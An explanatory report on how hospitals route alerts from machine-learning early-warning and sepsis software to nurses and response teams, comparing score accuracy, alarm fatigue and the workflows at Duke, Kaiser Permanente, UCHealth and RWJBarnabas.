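# Hospital Staff Who Respond to AI Early-Warning Alerts

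## Why an alert needs a person to act on it

Hospital early-warning software uses a patient's electronic record to estimate how likely the patient is to become dangerously ill within hours. When the estimate crosses a set threshold, the software produces an alert, such as a pop-up in the record, a page to a nurse's phone or a coloured entry on a list. Someone then has to read the alert, judge whether it fits the patient's condition and see that a physician orders any tests or treatment needed. In some hospitals, the nurse already caring for the patient does this. Others use an intermediary, who judges the alert and passes it to the staff treating the patient.

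### Deterioration and sepsis

Clinical deterioration is a worsening of a patient's condition that can lead to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. Zamò, Fonda and colleagues (2025) report in *What Evidence is Available on Rapid Response Systems Across Europe?* that it affects 3% to 9% of hospital patients. Much of it happens on ordinary wards, where a nurse looks after several patients and measures their vital signs (pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature, oxygen level) every few hours. Intensive care staff monitor these signs continuously.

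Zamò and colleagues cite a finding that 59.4% of patients who had a cardiac arrest in hospital had at least one abnormal vital sign between one and four hours beforehand, though only 13.4% had a severely abnormal one. These figures leave out patients who had an abnormal sign, such as a fast pulse, and got better without arresting. A detection system has to tell the two groups apart before anyone knows the outcome.

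Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, gets special attention because it is common among patients who die and delay makes it worse. One in three adults who die in a US hospital had sepsis during that stay, according to *About Sepsis*, a guide from the CDC, the US public health agency. *The evolution of sepsis care* summarises the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2026 guidelines, which call for antibiotics within one hour when sepsis is likely and within three when it is only possible. US hospitals also have reason to hurry because Medicare, the federal insurer, has required them since 2015 to report how often they complete a sepsis treatment bundle, a fixed set of tests and treatments with a deadline in hours.

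No single test can confirm or rule out sepsis. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020), written by the team that built Duke University Hospital's sepsis software, cites a study in which experts reviewing patient cases often disagreed about who had sepsis. Two competent physicians may therefore disagree about whether a patient flagged by an alert has it.

### Detecting the patient, then responding

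Hospitals deal with deterioration through a rapid response system, which dates from about 1990 and has two parts. The afferent limb detects deterioration through vital-sign checks, scores and rules for calling for help. The efferent limb is the rapid response team, hospital staff with critical care skills who go to patients deteriorating outside intensive care. *Rapid Response Teams in low and middle-income countries* reports that nurses typically lead the team in England and the United States, while an intensive care doctor leads it in Australia.

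Hospitals are weaker at detecting deterioration than at responding to it. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* attributes most failures to rescue a patient, even in hospitals with a response team, to problems with monitoring, recognition or the call for help, all of which depend on individual bedside staff raising the alarm. Geisler, Hedegaard and Bucknall (2023), in *Piloting a Nurse-Led Critical Care Outreach Service*, list reasons nurses do not always call even when a patient meets the criteria: inexperience, fear of looking foolish, not knowing the criteria, and too much work. In their pilot on two wards of a Danish hospital, half of the breathing rates were missing from the data.

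The case for automatic notification borrows from industrial safety. If one person can miss the signs, there should be a second way to get help that does not depend on that person. Software can provide this, but it works from the same record, so it cannot use a breathing rate that nobody wrote down.

### From patient record to alert

The oldest scores don't need a computer. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), developed by the Royal College of Physicians in London, assigns points to each vital sign according to how far it is from normal, and the nurse adds them up. In *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration*, Muralitharan, Nelson and colleagues (2021) point out two weaknesses of such scores. The total describes the patient's current condition but doesn't show whether it is improving or worsening. It also scores each sign separately, although a fast pulse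 means something different in a patient with a fever than in one with a normal temperature.

Machine-learning software learns such relationships from past records. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on 901,491 past admissions at seven hospitals, using 97 items from each record, including age, vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' entries and recent trends. The model consists of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Whenever a new observation enters the record, the software recalculates the patient's risk of intensive care or death and converts it to a score from 0 to 100. The hospital picks a threshold, for example 93, and a score at or above it triggers an alert. In the validation data, only about one in eleven readings at or above 93 was followed within 24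 hours by a transfer to intensive care or a death on the ward, so a score of 93 does not mean a 93% chance of deterioration.

The Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available score of this kind, comes with Epic's health records software. It also runs from 0 to 100. It updates every 15 minutes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, according to Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026) in *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*.

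### How often an alert is right

Two numbers describe the quality of an alert. Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the software flags. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose the software flags five patients one night and one of them deteriorates. The positive predictive value is one in five, or 20%. If a sixth patient deteriorates without an alert, the software has caught one of two cases, so its sensitivity is 50%. A positive predictive value of 20% is realistic, since Sendak and colleagues report that figure for the threshold Duke chose for its sepsis software.

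Positive predictive values are low mainly because deterioration is rare at any given moment. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. At a threshold of 41, the Epic index flagged 50.7% of the readings that preceded deterioration within 24 hours and correctly stayed below the threshold for 91.5% of the rest. The paper's figures imply that only about 110 in every 10,000 readings preceded deterioration. The index would flag about 56 of those 110 and about 840 of the other 9,890, so only 56 of roughly 900 alerts would be correct, a positive predictive value of 6.3%.

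A hospital that raises the alert threshold gets fewer false alerts but misses more patients. When Churpek and colleagues raised the eCARTv5 threshold from 93 to 97, positive predictive value rose from 9.0% to 14.2%, but sensitivity fell from 51.8% to 38.6%. Edelson and colleagues found the same trade-off in every score they tested, including the three shown below.

| Score and threshold | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Alerts per correct alert | Median warning time |
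|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5, 94 | 52.2% | 17.3% | 5.8 | 22 hours |
| eCARTv5, 97 | 42.5% | 23.3% | 4.3 | 11 hours |
| NEWS, 5 | 51.5% | 9.5% | 10.5 | 31 hours |
| NEWS, 7 | 31.5% | 19.1% | 5.2 | 8 hours |
| Epic index, 41 | 50.7% | 6.3% | 15.9 | 31 hours |
| Epic index, 54 | 24.2% | 14.5% | 6.9 | 1 hour |

The percentages refer to single readings. The warning time runs from a patient's first alert to the deterioration, and patients the score missed count as zero hours. Edelson has a post at AgileMD, a company linked to eCART, so the ranking at the top deserves some caution. The finding that simple NEWS beat the Epic index does not depend on that link. The figures also do not transfer directly from one hospital to another. At a threshold of 97, eCARTv5 was right 23.3% of the time at Yale and 14.2% in the validation by Churpek and colleagues, which covered 21 hospitals and sampled readings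 differently.

Even a correct alert may be useless if the team is already treating the patient. Arvelo and colleagues note that nurses often notice agitation, confusion or laboured speech before anything abnormal reaches the record. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* argues that a score has to add to what is already clinically evident and give staff something they can act on. A useful alert can also be counted as a false alarm, as when a nurse responds to it and the physician's treatment keeps the patient out of intensive care.

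### Who can receive the alert

The bedside nurse, who is responsible for the patient during the shift, is the obvious recipient. The nurse can go to the patient at once, repeat the vital signs, and call a physician or the rapid response team. The nurse also knows things that aren't in the record, such as how the patient looked an hour ago. But the alert interrupts someone who is caring for several other patients, and although it is meant to catch signs this nurse missed, it depends on the same nurse to respond.

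A charge nurse runs the whole ward or department for the shift, and can respond to an alert by sending a more experienced colleague to the room or rearranging the workload. However, the charge nurse usually knows each patient less well than the bedside nurse does, and has no more power to order treatment.

A rapid response nurse belongs to the rapid response team and in some hospitals also screens the software's alerts. This nurse has critical care skills and can examine the patient in person. A new deterioration alert went live at Duke Raleigh Hospital in January 2026. Under the procedure that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) described in April 2026, the nurse who gets the page reads the chart and then briefly assesses the patient at the bedside. If the patient is actively deteriorating, the nurse calls a rapid response and confers with the attending physician. For a lesser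 concern, the nurse contacts the physician on first call and the bedside nurse.

Remote monitoring nurses, such as Kaiser Permanente's virtual quality nurse consultants, review alerts off-site. One nurse can cover patients in several buildings and work without the interruptions of a ward. However, the nurse has only the record and the telephone, and must rely on somebody at the hospital to look at the patient.

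The attending physician, the senior physician responsible for the patient, decides on the diagnosis and treatment. Sending every alert straight to attendings would remove a step, but it would also send all the false alerts to the people whose time is hardest to replace. If a nurse receives the alert first, the nurse can't make the final decision. Sendak and colleagues write that rapid response nurses at Duke had a clear directive not to diagnose or treat sepsis independently. The nurses could phone the attending and make the case for treatment, but the attending could refuse.

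### Duke's pop-up

Duke adopted this arrangement after first sending alerts to frontline nurses. In 2015 its hospitals in North Carolina were running NEWS inside the electronic record, which showed those nurses a pop-up. *Minimal Impact of Implemented Early Warning Score and Best Practice Alert* (Bedoya et al., 2019) compared 42,402 patients from a year before this system was introduced with 42,920 from a year after, at one academic and one community hospital. The pop-up fired 175,357 times, about four times for every patient in the later group. Only 7.4% of alerts at the community hospital and 2.2% at the academic hospital correctly predicted an event within 12 hours.

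The rate of intensive care transfer or death did not measurably change. The adjusted hazard ratios, which compare the rate after the change with the rate before, were 0.94 at the academic hospital and 0.90 at the community one. Both uncertainty ranges included 1, the value for no effect, but a small benefit remains possible. Bedoya and colleagues attributed the result to the score's poor performance and to the nurses, who "generally ignored" it.

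Sendak and colleagues, citing a study by Bedoya and colleagues, report that the pop-up fired more than 100 times a day for certain high-risk patients and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. They describe the project as an attempt to detect sepsis, although NEWS is a general score. Staff had reason to cancel them, since a nurse at the academic hospital who dismissed every pop-up unread would have been right about 98 times in 100, but the pop-ups that mattered looked exactly the same as the rest. The tendency to ignore alerts after receiving too many false or useless ones is called alarm fatigue, and telling nurses to pay more attention does little to reduce it while so few of the alerts are useful.

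As a remedy, Bedoya and colleagues favoured a better score, and showed that refitting NEWS to the hospitals' own data improved its performance. The team behind Sepsis Watch, Duke's later sepsis software, built a new model and also changed who received the alerts, so that a rapid response nurse would screen them and telephone the physician. Because Duke made both changes together, its experience cannot show how much of any later improvement came from the nurse.

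Duke has followed the same pattern since. In May 2025, its main hospital began using a deterioration tool that pages the response team's charge nurse, then sends nothing more about that patient for six hours. DIHI counted an average of 8.7 pages a day. The old pop-up averaged about 480 alerts a day across two hospitals, but it covered far more patients than the new tool, which runs only in intermediate and step-down units.

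## Hospital reports on who receives the alert

Several American health systems send early-warning alerts to someone other than the staff already treating the patient. Duke, Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, UCHealth in Colorado and RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey each chose a different recipient. Nearly all the public detail comes from people who built or run these programmes. They know what their hospital set up and why, but they have less reason to describe how the work goes when things are difficult.

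### A nurse with a tablet at Duke

Duke switched on Sepsis Watch at noon on 5 November 2018, in the emergency department of its main hospital. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues explain in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020) that the team started there because 55% of the hospital's sepsis cases began within 12 hours of the patient's arrival in that department. After the pop-up alert failed, the team doubted that frontline staff should get more alerts. It chose rapid response nurses because earlier studies had linked response teams to faster treatment and better completion of sepsis bundles.

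The clinicians on the project also told Sendak and colleagues, for a case study of the project, that most failures in sepsis treatment came from poor follow-up rather than missed detection. The hospital's figures for March to August 2018 fit that view. Of 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department, 90% had a blood culture within three hours, which suggests that staff already suspected an infection. Only 62% received antibiotics in that time, and only 51% had the culture, the antibiotics and a lactate test, which helps show how severe the sepsis is. Whoever received the alert would therefore have to follow the patient for hours afterwards.

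The tablet showed a card for each patient, and new arrivals started on a list called Triage. Every five minutes the software checked each record against a fixed definition of sepsis and gave a black card to patients who met it. Every hour a neural network estimated a patient's risk of soon meeting the definition, and patients with a risk above 60% got a red card. Black and red cards went to the top of the list. On an average day about 14 patients met the definition and about 7 were at high risk.

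The rapid response nurse phoned the emergency department's attending physician about each of those patients. The nurse then moved the patient to the Screened list if the attending saw no need for sepsis treatment, or to the Treatment list if the attending decided to treat. The Treatment list tracked each item of the 3-hour and 6-hour bundles. A fourth list, Monitoring, held patients who needed further evaluation. The nurse also wrote a standard note in the record of each patient who needed treatment, so that the admitting physician could finish the bundle.

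All of this happened by phone, while the nurse looked after other patients around the hospital. The emergency department's own staff did every test and gave every treatment, so the team avoided the phrase "code sepsis", which would have suggested that a specialist team was coming to share the patient's care, as happens with a stroke. Because the nurse could not diagnose sepsis, the attending had to review each case independently before the patient went on the Treatment list. Leaving the diagnosis to the attending also helped Duke with regulators, because the team wanted Sepsis Watch to count as decision support rather than a diagnostic device.

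These rules gave the nurse little discretion to filter alerts. About four in five red cards were false alerts, and the attending heard about every one, but from a colleague who could answer questions. Nurses soon began opening the patient's chart before they called so they could describe the whole case. According to Sendak and colleagues, the designers had not asked for this step, and it became one of the most useful things the nurse did.

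At the end of each 12-hour shift, the nurse handed the tablet and responsibility for Sepsis Watch to the next nurse. Besides the app, the tablet held a link to the patient records, phone numbers for everyone working in the emergency department, a map of the department and a two-minute feedback form. The map and phone list were included because rapid response nurses had previously had little contact with emergency physicians. In the four weeks before launch, the project's leaders spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relations between the two groups, alongside the nurses' training.

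### How Duke changed the role

At first, once a physician had ordered treatment, the rapid response nurse called the charge nurse who managed arrivals in the emergency department, and the charge nurse was supposed to tell the patient's bedside nurse. Duke had hoped to pass information through one person. But Sendak and colleagues found that the message had to reach whoever was about to act on it, for example by giving the antibiotics, so the rapid response nurse began calling the bedside nurse directly. Duke also started using a field in the patient's record that names the physician on first call, so the nurse did not have to work out whom to contact.

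A second version of the app followed in January 2019. The first version had three lists and a snooze function that hid a patient for 12 hours, so a snoozed patient could have developed sepsis and passed the six-hour limit for treatment without reappearing on the tablet. The new version dropped the snooze and kept every patient visible on one of the four lists. It also let nurses write longer comments about any patient, and it distinguished tests and drugs that a physician had ordered from those that staff had completed. The nurse using the app could then call the physician if nobody had ordered antibiotics, or the bedside nurse if the order had not been filled. Nurses had been tracking their patients on a standard paper form, and the update was meant to make the app more useful alongside the form without replacing it.

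Sepsis Watch is still in use, though it has changed since 2018. Duke extended it to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals, Duke Raleigh and Duke Regional, in June 2019. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025) reports that a new version, Sepsis Watch 2.0, went live at Duke Regional on 24 June 2024 and sent 614 pages about 436 patient visits in its first 60 days. With pages, nobody has to watch a tablet, but each page interrupts whatever its recipient is doing. The institute's *Impact Report Volume 26* (2026) lists Sepsis Watch among the warning models that have "long operated" at the main hospital. It is unclear how much of the original tablet routine survives there.

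Nurses do more with Duke's newer tool for deterioration of any kind than they did with Sepsis Watch, for which the nurse read a chart and made a call. At Duke Raleigh, a nurse using the newer tool also goes to the bedside, then keeps the patient on a rounding list for the next 24 hours and writes a note, as DIHI described in April 2026. Nurses at the main hospital also helped change the tool, lengthening the pause between pages about the same patient from four hours to six and excluding patients receiving only comfort care. For Duke Regional, DIHI planned to set the alert thresholds partly by how much work the nurses there could take on.

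Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) also tested Duke's Sepsis Watch model on emergency patients at Summa Health, a community health system, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. But a hospital can test or buy the model without adopting the nurse's role, which took much of Duke's effort.

### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente first tried its deterioration software, the Advance Alert Monitor, at two hospitals in South San Francisco and Sacramento. *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (Dummett, Adams and colleagues, 2016) describes this pilot, in which hospital staff saw the scores themselves. The software calculated each patient's risk of deterioration over the next 12 hours, updated it every six hours and displayed it on the patient lists in the electronic record. Staff were expected to respond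 to a risk of 8% or more.

A rapid response nurse checked the scores, took a new set of vital signs from any patient above the threshold and notified the bedside nurse, a social worker and the hospitalist (a physician who specialises in the care of hospital inpatients). The hospitalist reviewed the chart again, examined the patient and ordered any treatment. The social worker made sure that the patient had named someone to make decisions if the patient became unable to. The rapid response nurse also attended cardiac arrests, stroke alerts and ordinary calls for help, and the protocol ranked software alerts below cardiac arrests and calls from the ward.

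The pilot exposed gaps in procedure. Soon after it began, an alert fired for a patient who had just moved from intensive care to a ward, and the team realised there was no rule for which physicians were responsible for such patients. Alerts at shift changes caused similar confusion, and Kaiser had to rewrite the procedure several times. The six-hourly updates also clashed with physicians' rounds, so each hospital chose its own update times. Kaiser eventually made the hospitalists responsible for the whole process, working with the rapid response nurse.

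Documenting the response was harder still. Poor notes could expose physicians and the hospital to malpractice claims, but a long form might lead busy staff to write nothing. Kaiser went through more than 30 versions before settling on a short checklist covering the main danger to the patient and the plan for dealing with it. Dummett and colleagues add that staff saw less urgency in documenting an alert about something that might happen in 12 hours. Earlier alerts give staff more time to act, but also make it easier to delay.

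*What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) reports that when Kaiser extended the programme to 19 more hospitals, it removed the scores from frontline staff's screens and placed a remote monitoring nurse between the software and the rapid response nurse. The remote nurses monitor all 21 hospitals day and night, and the programme handles about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly two a day at each hospital.

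*Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile by AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality, describes the current sequence. The software updates the scores every hour. When a patient's score crosses the threshold, a remote nurse reads the chart and, if it supports the alert, contacts the rapid response nurse. The two nurses discuss the case. The rapid response nurse then assesses the patient and has three hours from the alert to consult the hospitalist and record the assessment. The hospitalist and the ward team agree on a plan with the patient and family. The plan may involve more intensive treatment or, for some patients, palliative care to provide comfort and relieve symptoms. Later the remote nurse checks the chart to see whether the evaluation took place.

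Kaiser's main stated reason for the change was to standardise work across 21 hospitals. Its press release (Kaiser Permanente, 2020) also mentions that hospital alerts had multiplied so much that they caused alert fatigue among nurses. The pilot suggests another advantage, which is that a remote nurse can keep checking the list of scores when a rapid response nurse would be called away to a cardiac arrest.

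Accounts differ on how much remote nurses can withhold alerts from hospital staff. AHRQ and an article by Kaiser Permanente describe nurses who decide whether anyone at the hospital needs to respond. Paulson and colleagues describe a preliminary chart review followed by contact with the rapid response nurse, and do not mention alerts that the remote nurse closes without contacting the hospital. The difference affects patient safety because ward staff no longer see the score, so they may never learn of an alert that a remote nurse wrongly closes. They can still call for help based on what they see at the bedside.

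The arrangement is also expensive. Kaiser decided that each hospital needed the equivalent of 4.2 full-time rapid response nurses. At 40 hours a week each, that is enough to keep one nurse on duty for all 168 hours of the week, with no hours left over to cover holidays or sickness. The remote nurses are an additional expense.

### UCHealth's nurses with cameras

UCHealth also moved its alerts to a central site after an attempt to use them on the wards failed. Its software looked for sepsis and other kinds of deterioration. A three-month pilot sent the alerts to the nurses and doctors treating the patients, and UCHealth found that they caught no more sepsis cases than before and caught them no earlier. When its chief medical information officer, CT Lin, asked staff why, they told him they were fully occupied with patients who were already sick and found it hard to think about someone who might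 get sick in 12 hours. The Colorado Sun reported this in November 2023.

UCHealth sent the alerts to its Virtual Health Center, in an office building in Aurora, where intensive care nurses work around the clock. Raising the threshold would have produced fewer alerts, but UCHealth did not want to miss patients. Each nurse sits in front of six monitors and watches as many as 500 patients. When an alert arrives, the nurse opens the patient's chart and can look into the room through a camera. The nurse then decides whether the alert needs action and, if so, contacts the bedside staff or calls the hospital's response team for sepsis or deterioration.

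UCHealth's nurses can use the camera to see what a chart can't show, such as whether a patient is struggling to breathe or sitting up and eating lunch. This may let them dismiss a false alert without disturbing the ward. They can't feel the patient's skin or repeat a blood pressure reading remotely, so a doubtful case needs someone in the room.

Moving the alerts did not solve the problem of late data entry, which Lin also described. Some ward nurses had been too busy to enter vital signs when they took them, so they wrote the numbers on their arms and typed them in at the end of the shift. The software then produced a burst of alerts based on readings that were hours old. A nurse in Aurora has more time to sort through these alerts than a ward nurse who is about to go home, but the warning is just as late. A camera helps only if the nurse has another reason to look at that patient earlier.

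### RWJBarnabas's texts to the response team

RWJBarnabas removed the screening nurse. It uses the Epic Deterioration Index and sorts patients into three groups: green up to a score of 30, yellow from 31 to 59, and red from 60. A red score triggers a text message to the rapid response team's phones with the main reason for the alert. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that an internal committee chose the team over the attending physician or bedside nurse to minimize administrative work and avoid delays in care. The health system tried the arrangement at its main hospital starting in May 2023, then at three hospitals whose response teams had different members, before extending it to the whole system in March 2024.

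The team usually consists of a nurse and either a physician or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner. *RWJBarnabas Initiatives Reduce Hospital Mortality Rate by 20%* (Cheney, 2024) describes the team's work through an interview with Andy Anderson, the system's chief medical officer. The team goes to the bedside, examines the patient, decides on the spot whether the patient needs intensive care and tells the patient's care team what it found. The alert thus reaches people who can both examine the patient and order treatment, whereas at Duke or Kaiser a nurse has to bring in a physician before treatment can start.

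RWJBarnabas uses a high threshold and software rules instead of a screening nurse. According to Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, the software sends no text if the patient already receives intensive care or only comfort care, or has had a rapid response call or a sepsis alert in the past six hours. These rules can filter out plainly redundant alerts, but not alerts for patients whose scores are high for a harmless reason. At Kaiser and UCHealth, nurses make that judgement.

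In July 2026, RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reported that rapid response calls took place in 37.5% of high-risk patients' hospital stays under the new system, up from 25.3% before it. Most of these stays therefore had no recorded call, although Anderson's description suggests that a team goes to the patient for every red alert. The suppression rules probably explain some of the gap. Team members may also have read the chart or visited the patient without recording a formal call, in which case somebody is still screening alerts, but less visibly. The RWJBarnabas statement mentions alerts in the electronic record as well as the texts, so ward staff may still receive some.

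### The four arrangements compared

| Programme | First recipient | Who screens the alert | Who sees the patient | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke, Sepsis Watch (as launched in 2018) | Rapid response nurse with a tablet | The same nurse reads the chart, but must phone about every red or black card | Emergency department staff | Emergency attending |
| Kaiser, Advance Alert Monitor | Remote monitoring nurse | Remote nurse, then both nurses together | Rapid response nurse and hospitalist | Hospitalist and ward team, with the patient and family |
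| UCHealth | Intensive care nurse at a central site | The same nurse | Central nurse by camera, then bedside staff or a response team | Treating staff at the hospital |
| RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | No separate screener, only rules in the software | Rapid response team | Response team on intensive care, in contact with the patient's care team |

Part of the difference is probably due to how much warning the software gives. Kaiser aims for 12 hours, so its process can include a chart review, a conversation between two nurses and a three-hour limit. RWJBarnabas waits for a score of 60 before it sends a text. At Yale New Haven, Edelson and colleagues found that the Epic index's median warning was only one hour, even at a lower threshold of 54. If RWJBarnabas's patients resemble Yale's, many red alerts arrive when the patient is already deteriorating, and a remote review would use up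 time that the team needs. RWJBarnabas now wants to catch patients whose scores are rising fast before they turn red. Those alerts would come earlier and more of them would be false, which would strengthen the case for a screening nurse.

The hospitals were also trying to fix different problems. Duke was concerned that physicians started treatment but nurses had no time to finish it, so it has a nurse track the treatment bundle. UCHealth's ward staff had no time to think about patients who might deteriorate later, so UCHealth gave that work to nurses who do nothing else. RWJBarnabas was concerned about delay, so it removed a step from the process.

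Some hospitals have considered the same problem and kept the alert on the ward. Harborview, a public hospital in Seattle, shows its sepsis alert to the bedside nurse as a red box around the patient's name. Dr Carlbom, a physician there, explained why in *The race to identify sepsis early*, published in Today's Hospitalist. Many of the hospital's physicians are trainees, both trainees and senior physicians rotate often, and the bedside nurses know the patients best. The nurse usually assesses the patient within an hour and looks for other causes, such as pain or alcohol withdrawal. If sepsis still seems likely, the nurse pages a physician or advanced practice clinician, who responds within half an hour. Harborview's nurse does much of the work that Kaiser divides between two nurses, and has the benefit of having seen the patient all day, but must also care for other patients.

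Goshen Health, in Indiana, chose unit secretaries, who have no clinical role, to receive sepsis alerts. After some trial and error, it found that they were the best people for the task because they sit at a workstation all day, Infection Control Today (2026) reported. The secretary takes the alert to a physician or other clinician, who judges whether sepsis is likely. If it is, staff start a paper tracking sheet and pass the case to the nurse. Secretaries can make sure that alerts don't go unread, but they can't tell which ones are false, so clinicians at Goshen see the false alerts too.

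### Limits of the builders' own accounts

These accounts cannot show which recipient is best, because no hospital changed only the recipient. Duke also introduced a new model. Kaiser gave every hospital a properly staffed response team and palliative care seven days a week while it was moving alerts to remote nurses. UCHealth changed the recipient, the workplace and the number of patients per nurse, and gave nurses a camera. If patients did better afterwards, any of these changes might be the reason.

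These reports also rely on people with an interest in the result. Most of those who wrote about Sepsis Watch work at Duke, which licensed the model to a company, Cohere Med, in July 2019. AHRQ is independent of Kaiser, but its profile names a Kaiser researcher as the contact, and five of the profile's seven footnotes cite papers by Kaiser staff. Reporters on UCHealth and RWJBarnabas relied mainly on interviews with executives. This doesn't make the descriptions false, but it does affect which stories get published. UCHealth's failed pilot and Duke's pop-up are public because each makes a good start to a story about what came next. A hospital that gave up on remote nurses would have little reason to issue a press release.

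There is also little evidence that staff accepted the new roles. Dummett and colleagues lacked the resources to formally survey clinicians, but they report that nobody had suggested stopping the system and that they found no patient complaints about it. A nurse who thought the alerts useless might well have ignored them quietly, as Duke's nurses did with the pop-up.

An official workflow can also leave out much of the work. The case study of Sepsis Watch includes the nurses' chart reading because an anthropologist with independent funding watched and interviewed the nurses. Hospitals that have published only a flow chart may have similar unrecorded steps, and another hospital that copied the flow chart would miss them.

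The most important omission is what happens to the patients whom an intermediary sets aside. A screening nurse can be wrong by passing on a false alert, which wastes somebody's time, or by dismissing a true one, which may lead to a patient's death. To compare these errors, a hospital would have to follow up the dismissed patients. For Sepsis Watch, Duke's committee chose regular measures of how many patients were flagged, how long they waited on the Triage list and how often staff completed the bundle on time. None covered patients who went on the Screened list and later turned out to have sepsis.

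### Who oversees the role

An intermediary works across departments that have separate managers, so someone has to settle disputes about who does what. Duke gave this task to a governance committee of nursing, physician and administrative leaders from the emergency department and the wards. The committee met monthly during the pilot, heard concerns from frontline staff and approved every change to the app and the procedure, including the switch to calling the bedside nurse. It also had to promote the app, organise training, track results and plan for the period after the pilot. At every meeting, it discussed individual cases in which staff had diagnosed or treated sepsis badly. The nurses received the weekly figures too, so they could see whether the patients they had phoned about got their antibiotics.

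Duke's clinicians agreed on targets in advance and discussed turning Sepsis Watch off if it missed them. A data safety monitoring board watched for harm. Sendak and colleagues call the board external, although the chief nursing officer sat on it. Duke created a full-time job working with frontline staff and the many departments involved. The innovation team normally handed projects over to the hospital after a year, but it kept responsibility for Sepsis Watch after launch. The team estimated that the project had taken about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and clinical trainees.

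Kaiser set up a permanent oversight committee for the Advance Alert Monitor, modelled on its committees for critical care and cardiac arrest. Each hospital is supposed to name a local lead and define every discipline's part in the response, and the hospitals compare results on joint calls. UCHealth's Virtual Health Center has its own chief nursing officer, so its nurses have a senior manager outside the wards they watch. At RWJBarnabas, lawyers helped write a guideline after physicians and some managers raised concerns. It states that the index supports a physician's judgement and does not replace it, and it protects the physician's right to disagree with a score. How a response team should record such a disagreement is a practical question, and Kaiser went through 30 drafts to work out questions of that kind.

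Kaiser's remote nurses also do some of the supervising, returning to charts to check whether rapid response nurses at another site have followed up on alerts. AHRQ reports that rapid response nurses have met the required steps more than 90% of the time. Kaiser measures this by looking for a standard phrase that the nurse enters in the record within three hours of the alert. The phrase shows that a nurse documented an assessment on time, but not how carefully the nurse examined the patient.

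## Interviews and observation of nurses and physicians

Researchers have to interview staff or watch them work to learn what the nurse told the physician and whether the physician listened, because a documentation check like Kaiser's can't show either. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight rapid response nurses and seven emergency attendings at Duke between January and April 2019, soon after Sepsis Watch went live.

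The nurses had 4 to 30 years of nursing experience and had spent seven months to five years on the response team. The physicians had been attendings for nine months to 16 years. Department leaders sent the invitations, and Sandhu interviewed each person face to face for about 35 minutes. Four of the fifteen, three nurses and one physician, had helped develop Sepsis Watch, and several of the study's authors were inventors of its model. Both facts may have made the answers more favorable, especially the nurses'.

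Fifteen interviews are enough to establish that nurses group their calls, how they do it and why, but not how often they do it or what share of Duke's emergency physicians resented the calls. Sandhu and colleagues stopped when further interviews produced no new themes, a common rule in this kind of research, but following it doesn't add the views of people who never agreed to talk. Recruitment methods can also leave people out. For *Exploring Ward Registered Nurses' Emotional Responses When Caring for Clinically Deteriorating Patients* (2026), a study at three British teaching hospitals, members of the critical care outreach team (nurses and other specialists who help wards with deteriorating patients) gave information sheets to ward nurses they had just worked with. A nurse who had struggled with such a patient and never got the team's help would not have received one.

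### How nurses made the calls

*How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023), a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article, describes how rapid response nurses now had to phone emergency attendings about patients the nurses had never seen. The nurses had rarely worked with these attendings, and one remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?" The calls required nurses to prompt senior physicians, although in most hospitals physicians direct nurses.

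The nurses worked out for themselves how to handle the calls to physicians. Before phoning, they read why the patient had come in, the medical history, the vital signs, the laboratory results and the drugs already given. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that emergency staff's notes were the most useful part because they showed what the physicians were already thinking. During the call, the nurse would mention a detail from the chart to show that they had already reviewed the case. In one nurse's example, the nurse gives the patient's name, room and risk, and notes that the patient came in with a cough and has already had antibiotics and a lactate test. The nurse then asks whether the physician is thinking of sepsis, which leaves the diagnosis to the physician but still requires an answer.

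Nurses also grouped patients by area of the emergency department so that one call could cover several of them. Sepsis Watch put an average of about 21 patients a day into its two most urgent categories, so separate calls would have meant a call roughly every 70 minutes, day and night, not counting follow-up. But with grouping, the first patient has to wait until the nurse has reviewed the others. Hao writes that the nurses settled on a single call a day, but Sandhu and colleagues mention no such limit, and one daily call would make little sense for a treatment bundle with a three-hour deadline.

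The nurses avoided phoning just before a shift change, when physicians are finishing their work and handing over patients. Some opened with "how are you" or asked whether it was a good time, and used the reply to judge how busy the physician was. Many thought it important to be brief, direct and polite. But one nurse said it could take an hour or two to get through if the attending was in the middle of a resuscitation.

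### The physicians' complaints

The attendings liked the calls less than the nurses did. One told Sandhu and colleagues that every call was "completely disruptive to workflow", and that a call with no new information was worse. A call was useful only if it came after the attending had evaluated the patient but before they had diagnosed sepsis or finished the bundle. That interval can be short, and the nurse, who worked elsewhere in the hospital, had to guess when it was.

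One physician thought the calls were often redundant because ordering blood cultures triggered them. A call from Sepsis Watch seemed to follow sixty minutes after each order, which is plausible because the software recalculated risk every hour. If the order did raise the score, the alert reflected the physician's own suspicion of infection, which the physician had already considered before deciding against the full bundle.

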